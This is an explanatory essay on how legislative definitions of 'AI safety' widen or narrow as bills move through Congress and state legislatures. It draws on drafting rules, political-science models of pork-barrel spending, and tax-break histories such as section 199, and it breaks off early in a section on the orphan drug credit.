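# How the legal meaning of AI safety changes as bills pass through legislatures

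## Statutory definitions and how to tell that one has widened

AI safety is the prevention of harm from artificial intelligence systems, but people who work on it disagree about which harms count. Some mainly mean catastrophes, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or humans losing control of very capable systems. Others also include discriminatory lending software and chatbots that deepen a user's depression. The disagreement matters legally when a legislature funds "AI safety research" or requires companies to guard against AI risks, because someone then has to define those terms. The definition can change several times before a bill becomes law.

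One hypothesis is that definitions of AI safety tend to widen as bills pass through legislatures, like those in some tax breaks and grant programs, and that work on catastrophic risk loses money, staff or attention as a result. Legislators also narrow definitions, so the hypothesis needs checking against the bills' texts. This requires some knowledge of what a definition does in a law and a rule for deciding when one has widened.

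### What a definition section does

A federal bill usually gathers its defined terms in one section, and courts apply those definitions even where ordinary usage differs. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2021), a guide from Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, illustrates this with *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). In the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who reports a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Somers had told only senior managers. An appeals court let the retaliation claim go ahead anyway, partly because few people report both inside the company and to the regulator. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the definition covered only people who had reported "to the Commission".

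In a benefit provision, which gives money, a tax break or an institutional mandate, the definitions help determine what the money can be spent on and who can claim the tax break. According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), language that permits a government activity implicitly authorizes Congress to appropriate unlimited sums for it, unless the bill sets a limit. So a drafter who adds algorithmic bias to the subjects an AI safety office may study also authorizes spending on that subject, though Congress still has to appropriate the money. A tax credit needs no appropriation, so any company whose spending fits the definition can claim it. In a duty provision, which requires something of a company and penalizes failure, the definitions determine which companies must comply and what they must guard against.

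A drafter can widen a statutory definition by changing one verb. If Congress writes that "AI safety research" *means* work on three listed subjects, nothing else qualifies. If it writes *includes*, other subjects may qualify too.

Checking whether a law has widened may also require looking at terms other than "AI safety". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, argues that companion terms such as "developer" or "high-risk system" often determine whom a law covers. For example, the sponsor of California's 2025 law on frontier models wanted it to reach only a few well-resourced companies. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and that threshold is high enough to exclude everyone else.

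When Congress leaves a term undefined, a court looks for a definition in the statute that the bill amends, then in a short list of default definitions at the front of the US Code. If neither defines the term, the court uses its ordinary meaning at the time of enactment, or a specialist meaning if the field has a settled one. "AI safety" has no settled specialist meaning, so if a legislature funds it without defining it, whoever runs the program, or a judge, decides what it means.

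A government can change its name for a technology without changing the legal definition. In an executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey noted the next day, in *AI by any other name?*, that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The new name alone did not change anyone's eligibility for a grant or anyone's duties, but a new legal definition could change both.

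### Where the wording can change

Drafters seldom write definitions from scratch. After talking with legislative staff, Cavello and colleagues concluded that bills reuse older definitions whole or with light edits, sometimes without the companion terms that had limited the original. The definition of AI that Congress wrote for the Pentagon in 2018 has five overlapping parts. Mark Dalton, who analyzes it in the handbook, thinks its drafters chose to be comprehensive rather than precise. Later drafters have borrowed it by simple cross-reference more often than any other definition. A bill can therefore already be broad when it is introduced.

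The bill then goes to a committee, which may hold a markup, a meeting at which members vote on changes. *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (Davis and Rybicki, 2025) explains that the committee can send the bill back unamended, with several separate amendments, or with a substitute that replaces the entire text. Separate amendments are easy to trace, but a substitute is harder because any clause may have moved or vanished. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a committee can also write a new "clean" bill during the markup instead of reporting the one it received. The earlier wording then remains under the old bill number, and a reader who follows only the new number will miss it.

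Most bills on the House floor go through a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments. For the rest, the majority's leaders usually decide in advance which amendments members may offer, and these must normally concern the bill's subject. The Senate mostly has no such subject requirement, so a senator can attach an AI safety program to an unrelated bill.

Both chambers must then agree on identical text. They may exchange amendments or appoint negotiators to a conference committee. The Congressional Research Service's *House Conferees* (2021) states that House negotiators must settle each disputed point within the range set by the two chambers' versions. Suppose the House has voted for research on mass-casualty misuse of AI, and the Senate for the same research plus work on algorithmic bias. The negotiators may keep the bias work, drop it or accept part of it. They may not add job retraining,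 or delete words if the deletion would make the bill broader than both versions.

Conference negotiators often insert entirely new provisions despite this rule, and the House often waives its objection. A conference can therefore widen a definition beyond the broader chamber's text, which would be impossible if the House enforced the rule. Members cannot amend the result on the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress*. A definition widened in conference therefore mostly gets a single vote, on the whole package.

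After enactment, a later bill that adds a program to an existing statute picks up that statute's definitions, and a later bill that edits a definition changes the reach of every provision that depends on it. Congress also sometimes authorizes an agency to make rules under a law whose terms it has not defined, and Gibson (2024), in *Legal Definitions*, tells congressional researchers to look for the definition in those rules. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. Nicholas Garcia's introduction to the 2026 handbook overstates the decision's effect when it says that Congress can no longer leave defining terms to agencies.

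### Horizontal and vertical widening

The vocabulary for describing these changes comes from psychology, where Nick Haslam coined "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual broadening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The concept later expanded vertically, to milder conduct such as unrepeated or unintended acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of conduct such as shunning and new settings such as workplaces and the internet.

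Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has widened both horizontally and vertically since people began applying it to AI. They start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They count systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or the erosion of democratic institutions, and existential risk as horizontal additions. The vertical change is that the bar for harm to health has dropped from injury and trauma to emotional wellbeing.

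The same terms can be applied to legislation. Fearnley and Habli track kinds of harm, but a statute also lists activities and recipients. Horizontal widening here therefore means that a definition starts to cover a new kind of harm, activity or recipient. Vertical widening means that it starts to cover milder cases of what it already covered, for instance through a lower damage threshold. A definition narrows when legislators raise a threshold, add an exemption or delete a category.

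Fearnley and Habli do not call the expansion progress or decline, but they see both benefits and drawbacks. A broader concept encourages developers and regulators to consider risks together, including how one aggravates another. It can also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could mean many things, their writers have to specify which harms they have dealt with. The drawbacks include factional quarrels within the field, a discipline overloaded with tasks, and "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as a safety advance. They also warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word stops guiding anyone's work.

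Their evidence is a selection of quotations from governments, research groups and academics. It shows that broad uses exist and carry some official weight. It does not measure how common those uses were in, say, 2015 and 2025, so it cannot show how far average usage moved. The benefits and drawbacks they describe are also argued rather than measured. Statutes provide better evidence of change because a bill has dated versions that anyone can compare.

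### The choice of baseline

Fearnley and Habli list existential risk as an addition because they start from the engineering definition of safety. They defend that choice by arguing that much AI safety work borrows engineering methods, that industrial standards already use the engineering definition, and that engineers broadly agree on what it means. This is a reasonable defense, but other people start from different definitions.

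Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the term "AI safety" to discussions from the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence and how to keep them controllable. By that history, existential risk was the original subject, and bias and mental wellbeing were added later. They would reserve "safety" for unintended harm and call defense against deliberate attackers "security", because the two need different tools. A checksum, for example, catches random errors in a message but is useless against an adversary who can recompute it. Their definition keeps bias within AI safety but excludes much deliberate misuse, even though help with mass-casualty weapons is central to what the recent frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois treat as catastrophic risk.

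The dispute over the term's origins became public in Washington in 2024. On March 5 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2024), a body of outside experts that advised the White House, held a public meeting to examine the concept of "AI safety". *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), published three days later by the news site Semafor, covered the debate. In Albergotti's account, a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade, while people who worked on bias or surveillance saw their fields as separate. But Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told him that academic researchers and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams had used the term broadly from the start, and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023 when it announced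 its AI Safety Institute.

Both histories can be partly true of different communities, and nobody can decide between them by reading a bill. A study of legislation can avoid the question by using an earlier legal text as its baseline.

### The case for each meaning

In its *Findings & Recommendations* (May 2024), the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee called AI safety "expansive", covering weak and powerful systems, near and distant risks, and discrimination as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It urged the US AI Safety Institute, then a few months old, to work on that basis.

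The committee reasoned partly that safety depends on where and how people use a system. It cited Chernobyl and the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907 as disasters to which organizational failure contributed as well as engineering. It also noted that 86 percent of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system can do, leaving its effects on users and society largely unexamined. The committee also reasoned that bias and similar harms were already known to hurt people, while it judged the evidence for catastrophic risk in 2024 to be "largely speculative". Nelson added the political argument that efforts to address youth mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers all had some support in both parties. On this view, a narrow definition leaves out people AI is already harming.

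The committee's example of a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin gives only limited support to the broad view. The car is biased, but it also hits people, so the engineering definition already covers it. The harder cases are those with no bodily injury, such as an unfair loan decision.

Advocates of a narrow meaning concentrate on those cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of human extinction from AI, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on existential risk, suggested that people name the problem they mean, such as deepfakes or open models. Albergotti compared the broad meaning to asking the federal workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions, and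 argued that no single body has the capacity for all of it.

One person at the meeting also feared that grouping content moderation with defense against bioweapons would make the whole field look like "woke AI" to conservatives, and so endanger the part that both parties might support. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, which fits that fear, though the changes may have had other causes.

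Albergotti's comparison is strongest as an argument about organization. A legislature could define safety broadly and still assign bias to one office and bioweapons to another, each with its own budget. The committee asked for substantial new funding alongside the wider remit. With that money, a broader definition need not take resources from catastrophic-risk work, but under a fixed budget each added purpose would compete for a share. Much of the disagreement depends on how budgets and staffing change after a definition widens, which none of the participants in 2024 had measured.

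### A clause-by-clause test

Comparing versions of a bill takes four steps.

1. Fix the baseline text. This will usually be the bill as introduced, or existing law where the bill amends a statute. If a governor vetoed an earlier bill and the sponsor returned with a new one, the vetoed text may be the better baseline, and the comparison has to name the one it uses.
2. Compare the versions clause by clause, including companion terms, thresholds and exemptions.
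3. Classify each change as horizontal widening, vertical widening, narrowing or no change in scope.
4. Ask whether the change alters a benefit or a duty. Courts generally do not let a title or statement of purpose override a law's operative text, so broad language there counts for little.

The invented changes below show how the classification works.

| Change between versions | Classification |
|---|---|
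| A research grant for mass-casualty risks now also covers algorithmic bias | Horizontal widening of a benefit |
| Universities join companies as eligible recipients of the grant | Horizontal widening of a benefit |
| Developers must report incidents that cause $100 million in damage, down from $1 billion | Vertical widening of a duty |
| The bill exempts companies below a revenue floor from reporting | Narrowing of a duty |
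| "Artificial intelligence" becomes "super intelligence", with the same definition | No change in scope |

A real edit can widen a duty in one respect and narrow it in another. Fearnley and Habli cite the European Union's AI Act as evidence of vertical creep, because it prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm". That phrase comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act adopted in 2024 uses "significant harm" instead. The new wording is no longer limited to two kinds of harm, so financial loss can count, but it excludes minor harm of every kind. Under the test, these are recorded as two separate changes to the same duty, a horizontal widening and a vertical narrowing.

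## Models of why legislators widen benefits and narrow duties

Political scientists have modeled why legislators spread public money more widely than a program's purpose seems to require. These models concern distributive benefits, such as dams. *Pork Barrel Politics* (Evans 2011) describes these as separable benefits that go to particular places or groups while taxpayers everywhere share the cost. An AI safety research grant also goes to someone in some legislator's district, so the models give a reason to expect benefit provisions to widen. Duties differ because their costs fall on a few companies that can oppose them.

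Nobody designed these models for statutory definitions. A legislator who puts a dam in a bill knows where it will go, but adding a category to a definition only makes more applicants eligible, and an agency then chooses among them. Evans points out that legislators shape eligibility rules and help constituents apply, so a definition can still direct money to their constituents, but less precisely. The models should therefore predict definitions less well than they predict dams.

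### Why a majority might include everyone

Studies of Congress repeatedly found that near-unanimous coalitions passed distributive bills. Early theorists had expected bare majorities, because if 51 members out of 100 can vote themselves projects and make everyone pay, adding a 52nd only reduces the winners' shares. Barry Weingast proposed an explanation for the larger coalitions in *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms* (1979).

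Weingast imagines an odd number N of legislators. Each wants one project, worth b to the home district and costing c, with b greater than c. All N districts split the bill for whatever passes. Under majority rule the smallest possible majority wins, and nobody knows in advance who will belong to it. Each legislator therefore has a probability a = (N+1)/2N of being included. The winners' projects cost every district ac, whether or not it gets one, so a legislator can expect

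a(b − ac) + (1 − a)(−ac) = a(b − c).

If the legislators agree beforehand that everyone gets a project, each receives b − c for certain, which is better because a is less than 1. This practice is called universalism.

Suppose there are five legislators, and each one's project is worth $10 million to their district and costs $5 million. If a coalition of three funds only its own projects, it spends $15 million, or $3 million per district. Each member gains $7 million, and the other two legislators each lose $3 million. A legislator with a 60 percent chance of being in the coalition has an expected gain of $3 million, while universalism, which funds all five projects, guarantees each legislator $5 million.

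The agreement is fragile, because once three members know they are the majority, they can get $7 million each by dropping the other two. Universalism therefore has to be a rule or habit that legislators settle on before they know who would win. It also depends on the projects being worth more than they cost. If each project cost $5 million and was worth only $4 million, every district would be sure to lose $1 million under universalism, compared with an expected loss of $600,000 under majority rule.

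A legislator may not know whether a university in her state or district would qualify for an AI safety grant if the bill's definition is limited to mass-casualty misuse. She then has a reason to add something the university already does to the definition, and to accept her colleagues' additions in return. Robert Stein and Kenneth Bickers, in *The geographic scope of domestic spending* (1995), report that distributive programs multiplied while their average size fell, and they argue that a program's appeal to legislators does not depend on its size. If they are right, legislators could want a phrase added to the definition even when it brings little money.

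### Shared costs and oversized projects

Universalism explains how many districts receive benefits. In *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) asked how large each project would be if every legislator could choose the size of the project in their own district.

In a simplified version of their model, a project of size x gives its district a benefit b(x) and costs c(x), which n districts split equally. The efficient size is where one more dollar of cost brings one more dollar of benefit, or b′(x) = c′(x). But the district pays only 1/n of each dollar, so its legislator keeps enlarging the project until b′(x) = c′(x)/n.

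Take a benefit of 12√x, a cost of x and three districts. The marginal benefit is 6/√x and the marginal cost is 1.

- The efficient size solves 6/√x = 1, which gives x = 36. The project is worth 72 and costs 36, a net gain of 36.
- The chosen size solves 6/√x = 1/3, which gives x = 324. The project is worth 216 and costs 324, a net loss of 108.

The larger project is still better for the legislator's own district. It brings the district 216 for a tax share of 108, a gain of 108, whereas the efficient project would bring 72 for a share of 12, a gain of 60. When all three legislators choose the larger project, each district pays 324 in total and has a net loss of 108. With these functions, the chosen size is 36n², so ten districts would each build a project of size 3,600.

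Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021) show in *Supplementary Materials for “The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending”* that the original model also counts money spent inside the district, such as a contract for a local builder, as a gain to the legislator. Under this model, salaries at an AI safety research center would benefit the local legislator even if the research made nobody safer.

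There is fairly direct evidence that cost sharing affects what legislators ask for. A 1986 federal law required local taxpayers to pay more toward water projects. According to *Changing the Price of Pork* (1999), the change cut proposed spending by 35 percent across the projects studied, and the federal part of that spending by 48 percent. Demand for large navigation projects was especially sensitive to how much local taxpayers had to pay. A requirement that recipients match part of an AI safety grant might restrain the widening of benefits in the same way.

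Re-election seems to matter too. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, which covers seven US states, found that legislators bring less state money to their districts when term limits stop them from running again.

The model assumes that benefits stay in the district. *The Law of k/n* (Chen and Malhotra 2007) notes David Primo and James Snyder's finding that the overspending result can disappear when benefits spill over or the project is a pure public good, one that everybody enjoys at once. Catastrophic-risk work looks like that kind of good. Research that prevents an AI-assisted pandemic protects every district, so each gets about 1/n of the benefit for 1/n of the cost, and its legislator has no special reason to overspend.

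She also has little reason to fight for it. Evans draws on David Mayhew's argument that members of Congress work hardest for benefits they can believably claim credit for, which very few can do for broad national policy. If one definition covers both catastrophic-risk research and local training centers, the training centers will probably have the more committed advocates. This is the best theoretical reason to worry about widening, but it is an inference from the models, and none of these studies tested it.

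### Why duties tend to shrink

Suppose a law would require five AI developers to run safety tests costing each of them $20 million a year, and that the tests would spare each of 300 million people an expected $1 of harm. The total benefit would be three times the cost. But each developer could justify spending millions on lobbying, while each member of the public would have too little at stake to justify spending an afternoon on it. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. James Q. Wilson later called the politics of laws like this one "entrepreneurial" because they usually need a determined sponsor to speak for the scattered beneficiaries.

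Companies can avoid most of what a bill would cost them without defeating it, by winning a higher threshold, an exemption or a shorter list of harms. The sponsor has a reason to agree, because each concession removes an opponent. If a bill covers fifty developers and a higher computation threshold leaves five, the other forty-five can stop lobbying. The remaining five may well be the ones whose models pose most of the catastrophic risk, so a duty can narrow a great deal without losing much of its original purpose. An exemption for models used only inside a company looks minor in the text but could be much more damaging.

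A developer that already runs the tests a duty requires may want the duty widened so that its rivals bear the same expense. A disaster, or a series of news stories about harm to children, can also hold the public's attention long enough to outweigh lobbying. The prediction that legislators will narrow duties is therefore less firm than the prediction that they will widen benefits.

The same developer can gain from a broad meaning of "safety research" in a tax credit and a narrow meaning of "safety risk" in a testing requirement. A bill containing both would probably define the terms separately, and a reader who looked only at the tax credit would be misled about how the bill's meaning of safety had changed.

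### Whether "AI safety" unites different groups

A definition can also widen without bargaining over money, because supporters understand the same term differently. In *Ideas as Coalition Magnets* (2016), Daniel Béland and Robert Henry Cox describe ideas that appeal to varied groups and that political entrepreneurs can use to build alliances. One of their examples is sustainability, which an environmentalist can take to mean limits on industry and a company can take to mean lasting growth. Such an idea is ambiguous and attractive, and it brings together people who had been at odds or indifferent to the issue.

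"AI safety" fits part of this description, since hardly anyone opposes safety. But in the 2024 debate over its meaning, people worried about extinction and people who worked on bias often saw their subjects as separate, so the term did not unite them. It was a plausible coalition magnet in 2023 and 2024 but looks weaker since the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Showing that it was one would require evidence that some group backed a bill because of the term and would otherwise have ignored or opposed it.

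Vagueness also stops helping when a drafter has to define a term with *means*, because a closed list shows each group whether it is covered. Sponsors who want to keep every group's support can write *includes* instead, or leave the term undefined. So this account predicts open-ended wording more than it predicts long lists.

### When a wider program leaves the original purpose better off

Let B be a program's budget and s the share that goes to its original purpose, so that purpose receives sB. A wider definition usually lowers s, which is dilution if B stays the same. But it may also attract enough support to raise B.

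Suppose a narrow program spends its entire $10 million budget on catastrophic-risk research, while a wider program might spend only 20 percent of its budget on it. If the wider program has $30 million, the research gets $6 million, less than under the narrow program. It gets more, $16 million, if the wider program has $80 million. The break-even budget is $50 million, five times the narrow program's, because the research gets only a fifth of the wider program's money.

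The chance of passing also matters. If the narrow bill has a one in five chance, its expected value to the original purpose is $2 million. If the $30 million version has a one in two chance, its expected value to that purpose is $3 million. A sponsor could then reasonably accept a definition that dilutes the program, since the narrow bill would probably fail and leave no program.

The formula can be misleading in three ways. The larger budget may include relabeled spending. If agencies were already spending $50 million of the $80 million on other things, only $30 million is new, and a fifth of that is $6 million. The share s may also fall after enactment as more applicants learn that they qualify, unless the law reserves a minimum for the original purpose. Model Cities, an urban program of the 1960s, spread its money over many more cities than its designers had planned. The formula can also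 understate funding, because some research serves several purposes. A method for detecting what a model has learned might help address both bias and bioweapons, and counting it under only one heading understates what the other receives.

### Tax credits without a cap

An appropriation has a fixed total, B, so every new recipient competes with the existing ones. Under an uncapped tax credit, B isn't fixed, so widening the definition takes nothing directly from the original claimants. If the credit rate is 20 percent, a company that spends $5 million on qualifying work gets $1 million, whether ten companies claim the credit or ten thousand do. The Treasury pays for the added claims, and the cost becomes apparent only as companies file their returns.

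Existing claimants of an uncapped tax break have little reason to resist newcomers, whereas grant recipients have good reason to, because newcomers compete with them for limited money. Section 199, a deduction for domestic manufacturing that also covered film production, had no overall cap. Some credits are capped, and adding eligible uses to them increases competition much as it would for a grant. For example, the Treasury awards only a limited amount of the New Markets Tax Credit, which is for investment in poor areas.

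Widening an uncapped tax credit can still hurt the activity it was meant to encourage, because that activity loses its cost advantage over others. Suppose a company is choosing between $1 million of testing for catastrophic misuse and $1 million of work on spam filters. If only the testing qualifies for a 20 percent credit, it costs the company $800,000, while the spam filters cost the full $1 million. If both qualify, each costs $800,000, and the credit no longer gives the company a reason to prefer the testing. The wider credit may also raise the wages of researchers whom both projects need. If the cost to the Treasury grows large enough, Congress may lower the rate or repeal the credit.

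### What the models predict

Successive versions of a bill, and later renewals of a program, can show whether these accounts are right.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Benefit provisions gain eligible purposes and recipients on the way to enactment | Final texts drop categories about as often as they add them |
| Duty provisions lose coverage through higher thresholds and new exemptions | Final texts cover more companies or more harms than the first versions |
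| Uncapped tax credits widen more than grants with fixed budgets | Grants widen just as much |
| Benefit definitions widen further when legislators renew a program | Renewals leave the list of purposes and recipients alone |
| Most added categories suit recipients in identifiable districts | Most added categories serve national purposes with no obvious local recipient |

Even if all of these held, catastrophic-risk work would not necessarily have lost anything. That depends on sB, which takes budget records to measure.

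### Objections

Many coalitions are much smaller than universalism predicts. Evans reports that Stein and Bickers examined federal assistance to congressional districts in the 1980s and did not find that the typical program area benefited even a bare majority of districts. Scott Frisch found in 1998 that Army Corps of Engineers water projects reached more than 90 percent of districts, but that most other kinds of earmark (money Congress directs to a named project) reached a minority. Weingast replied that universalism is impossible where most districts are ineligible, as with national park construction. But every district is presumably eligible for transportation earmarks, and a majority received them in only one of the six years Frisch studied.

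Evans explains small coalitions differently. Some members already support a bill with a national purpose on its merits, so its leaders need projects only to win the rest of a majority. In the 1987 highway bill, committee leaders gave projects to 76 House members, about 17 percent of the chamber. Other members then learned that withholding support could get them projects too. At the next renewal, 60 percent of House members received projects, and in 1998, 86 percent of districts did. If AI safety programs follow the same pattern, benefits could widen little between one bill's first and final texts, with most of the widening coming over a decade of renewals.

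A large majority in the final vote is poor evidence that a bill spread its benefits widely. *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (Dahm and Glazer, 2012) models a leader who controls the agenda for two periods. In the model, legislators support a proposal that benefits few of them because doing so preserves their chance of a reward later.

Tests of the shared-cost model that compare legislatures of different sizes have had mixed results. In the studies that Chen and Malhotra reviewed, larger city councils and other single-chamber bodies spent more. Among US states, larger upper chambers were associated with more spending, but larger lower chambers with no change or less. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) combined thirty articles and found no robust effect in either direction. Studies better designed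 to isolate cause, such as those comparing places just above and below a cutoff that sets council size, tended to find that larger bodies spent less.

These results weaken the claim that having more legislators increases spending. They are weaker evidence against the idea that legislators ask for more when others pay, which was tested more directly with the water projects. The size of Congress has barely changed in a century, so it could not explain why one AI bill widened and another did not.

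Party control may matter more than either model allows. Evans describes a mostly bipartisan distribution of projects before the mid-1990s and a growing advantage for the majority party afterward. Earmarks to universities are perhaps the closest parallel to research grants, and a study of the 1990s found that House members of both parties were equally likely to get at least one, but that majority members' earmarks were worth more. A majority could also delete a category that it associates with its opponents, such as algorithmic bias, and add one that its own voters like. That edit would both narrow and widen the bill, with no tendency toward universal coverage. In the model in *Party Discipline and Pork Barrel Politics*, tighter party discipline does not steadily reduce pork-barrel spending.

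Committees can block an addition by leaving it out of the bill they report, since members cannot amend most House bills on the floor. Frisch found that members of House appropriations subcommittees also received significantly more earmarks from their own subcommittees' bills than other members did. An AI safety definition might therefore widen only enough to suit the twenty or thirty people at a markup.

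Budget rules limit widening in a way the simple models leave out. The appropriations committees divide a fixed total among their subcommittees, and the one that funds CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, also funds NASA and the FBI. A larger AI safety program has to take money from something else in that bill, and the supporters of space missions are well organized. Tax credits face a looser constraint because pay-as-you-go rules call for offsetting savings, but Congress often waives those rules. Legislators who cannot raise B may still widen the definition, since adding a category requires no new money on the day of the vote. The original purpose is most likely to lose money when the definition widens and B stays the same.

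## Case histories of tax breaks whose scope grew or shrank

The models predict that tax breaks without a cap will widen easily. Several American tax breaks did widen a great deal, but Congress narrowed others by making fewer activities or places eligible. The histories show who asked for each change, when it happened, and whether the statute's wording changed.

### Section 199 and the meaning of manufacturing

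For three decades the United States gave its exporters a series of tax breaks that European governments challenged as illegal subsidies. By 2002 the European Union had won the right to impose more than $4 billion a year in penalties. Congress needed to repeal the latest version, but many members wanted to compensate the companies that would lose it. The stated aim of one early proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Job Protection Act of 2003*, was to preserve "jobs and production activities in the United States". A company that did all its manufacturing at home would have paid a tax rate of 31.5 percent instead of 35, according to The Vindicator's *Ryan, other reps back bill to increase manufacturing jobs*. A company that did some of it abroad would have received a smaller cut.

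The law Congress passed in October 2004 was much bigger. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2004 Corporate Tax and FSC/ETI Bill* describes it as a solution to the trade dispute that became an omnibus business tax bill. Its new section 199 let a business deduct a percentage of its income from "qualified production activities", starting at 3 percent and reaching 9 percent in 2010. At the full rate, a company with $1 million of qualifying income could deduct $90,000 and save $31,500 in tax. The law set no overall cap, so the cost depended on what counted as production.

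The 2003 bill of William Thomas, who chaired the House tax committee, already included film and software, according to HuffPost's 2013 investigation of the law's origins. Some of the changes to that bill narrowed it. The Joint Committee on Taxation's revenue estimates (2003) list one amendment that limited the construction and engineering benefit to projects in the United States, and another that required at least half of a film's production services to take place there.

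The House and Senate passed different versions in mid-2004. The table draws on the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Comparison of Certain Provisions of H.R. 4520* (2004) for both.

| Activity or claimant | House text | Senate text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and software | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Engineering and architecture | Covered | Covered, phased in by 2012 | Covered |
| Construction | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
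| Oil and gas extraction | Not named | Excluded | Covered |
| Electricity and water | Not named | Excluded | Covered |
| Unincorporated businesses | Excluded | Covered | Covered |

Whenever the chambers disagreed, the final law took the broader position. The clearest late expansion was for utilities, which negotiators added in conference, according to HuffPost. The negotiators did accept one important limit from the Senate, which capped the deduction at half of the wages a business paid.

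More than 110 companies and trade associations had registered to lobby on the legislation. Bechtel, a construction and engineering company, hired a lobbyist who had just left a senior staff job on the House tax committee. Former staff members and legislators told HuffPost that congressional leaders added provisions to win votes, much as the coalition models predict. White House economists had warned early in 2004 that because manufacturing was poorly defined, "firms would have an incentive to characterize themselves as in manufacturing".

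How much the definition widened depends on what it is compared with. The architects' trade association argued that its members had benefited from the old export break, which did cover engineering and architectural work, but only on projects abroad. Oil and gas companies could not make that argument, because the old break had explicitly excluded them.

Coffee roasting became the best-known example. An early draft excluded retailers, so Starbucks hired a former Senate Finance Committee lawyer and paid his firm $60,000 in 2004. The negotiators' report then included an example about a company that roasts coffee and sells it in its own shops. In *Manufacturing tax relief and eligibility* (2004), the Senate Finance Committee's two leaders explained that only the profit from roasting the beans qualified, not the profit from brewing and serving the coffee. If a latte earned a dollar of profit and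 roasting accounted for 20 cents of it, only the 20 cents counted. HuffPost therefore overstates the result when it describes a deduction on every cup sold. The committee's leaders also reported Starbucks's statement that beans it roasted in America for its foreign shops would have qualified under the old export break.

Starbucks said in 2013 that the deduction had saved it $88 million, an excellent return on the $60,000 it had spent. The example made the law look absurd, but Starbucks's savings were only about 0.15 percent of the roughly $60 billion the deduction had cost by then.

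The Congressional Research Service report *The Section 199 Production Activities Deduction* gives yearly estimates of the deduction's cost, which rise from $2.4 billion in 2005 to $20.0 billion in 2016. Only part of that increase could have come from a broadening definition. The deduction rate tripled in that period, which would have raised the cost to $7.2 billion even if qualifying income had stayed the same. Profits also grew, and companies recovering from the recession had more income to deduct from. When Congress passed the law, the official estimate for 2005 through 2014 was $76.5 billion. The yearly estimates for the same period add up to $90.7 billion. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the cost was foreseeable from the text Congress enacted.

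Manufacturers remained the main beneficiaries, with 66 percent of corporate claims by value in 2013, compared with 16 percent for the information sector and 3 percent for mining. Still, more than a third of all corporate taxable income qualified for the deduction. HuffPost notes that Congress never checked whether the deduction had created jobs, and nobody can say how many manufacturing jobs it saved.

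Changes after 2004 both expanded and limited the deduction. The Treasury wrote rules that counted mining and oil refining as production. Congress extended the deduction to Puerto Rico in 2006. In 2008 it relaxed the rules for film companies but limited the deduction for oil and gas to 6 percent. In 2015 it gave independent oil refiners a larger deduction.

A presidential panel recommended repealing the section 199 deduction in 2005, and a bipartisan deficit commission did so again in 2010. In 2016 the Obama administration instead proposed a larger deduction concentrated on manufacturing. Congress repealed section 199 in December 2017, in the same law that cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. The deduction had only reduced a company's rate on qualifying income to 31.85 percent, so corporate claimants were much better off under the new law. House Republicans had argued the year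 before that lower rates would make the deduction unnecessary. The wide definition had given many claimants a reason to defend the deduction, and Congress repealed it when it could offer most of them a lower rate.

### The orphan drug credit

Orphan drugs are medicines that companies neglect because too few people need them. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials and, for drugs they couldn't patent, seven years of exclusive marketing rights. *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?* (Herder, 2017) emphasizes that the original definition required a disease so rare that a company had "no reasonable expectation" of recovering its costs from American sales.

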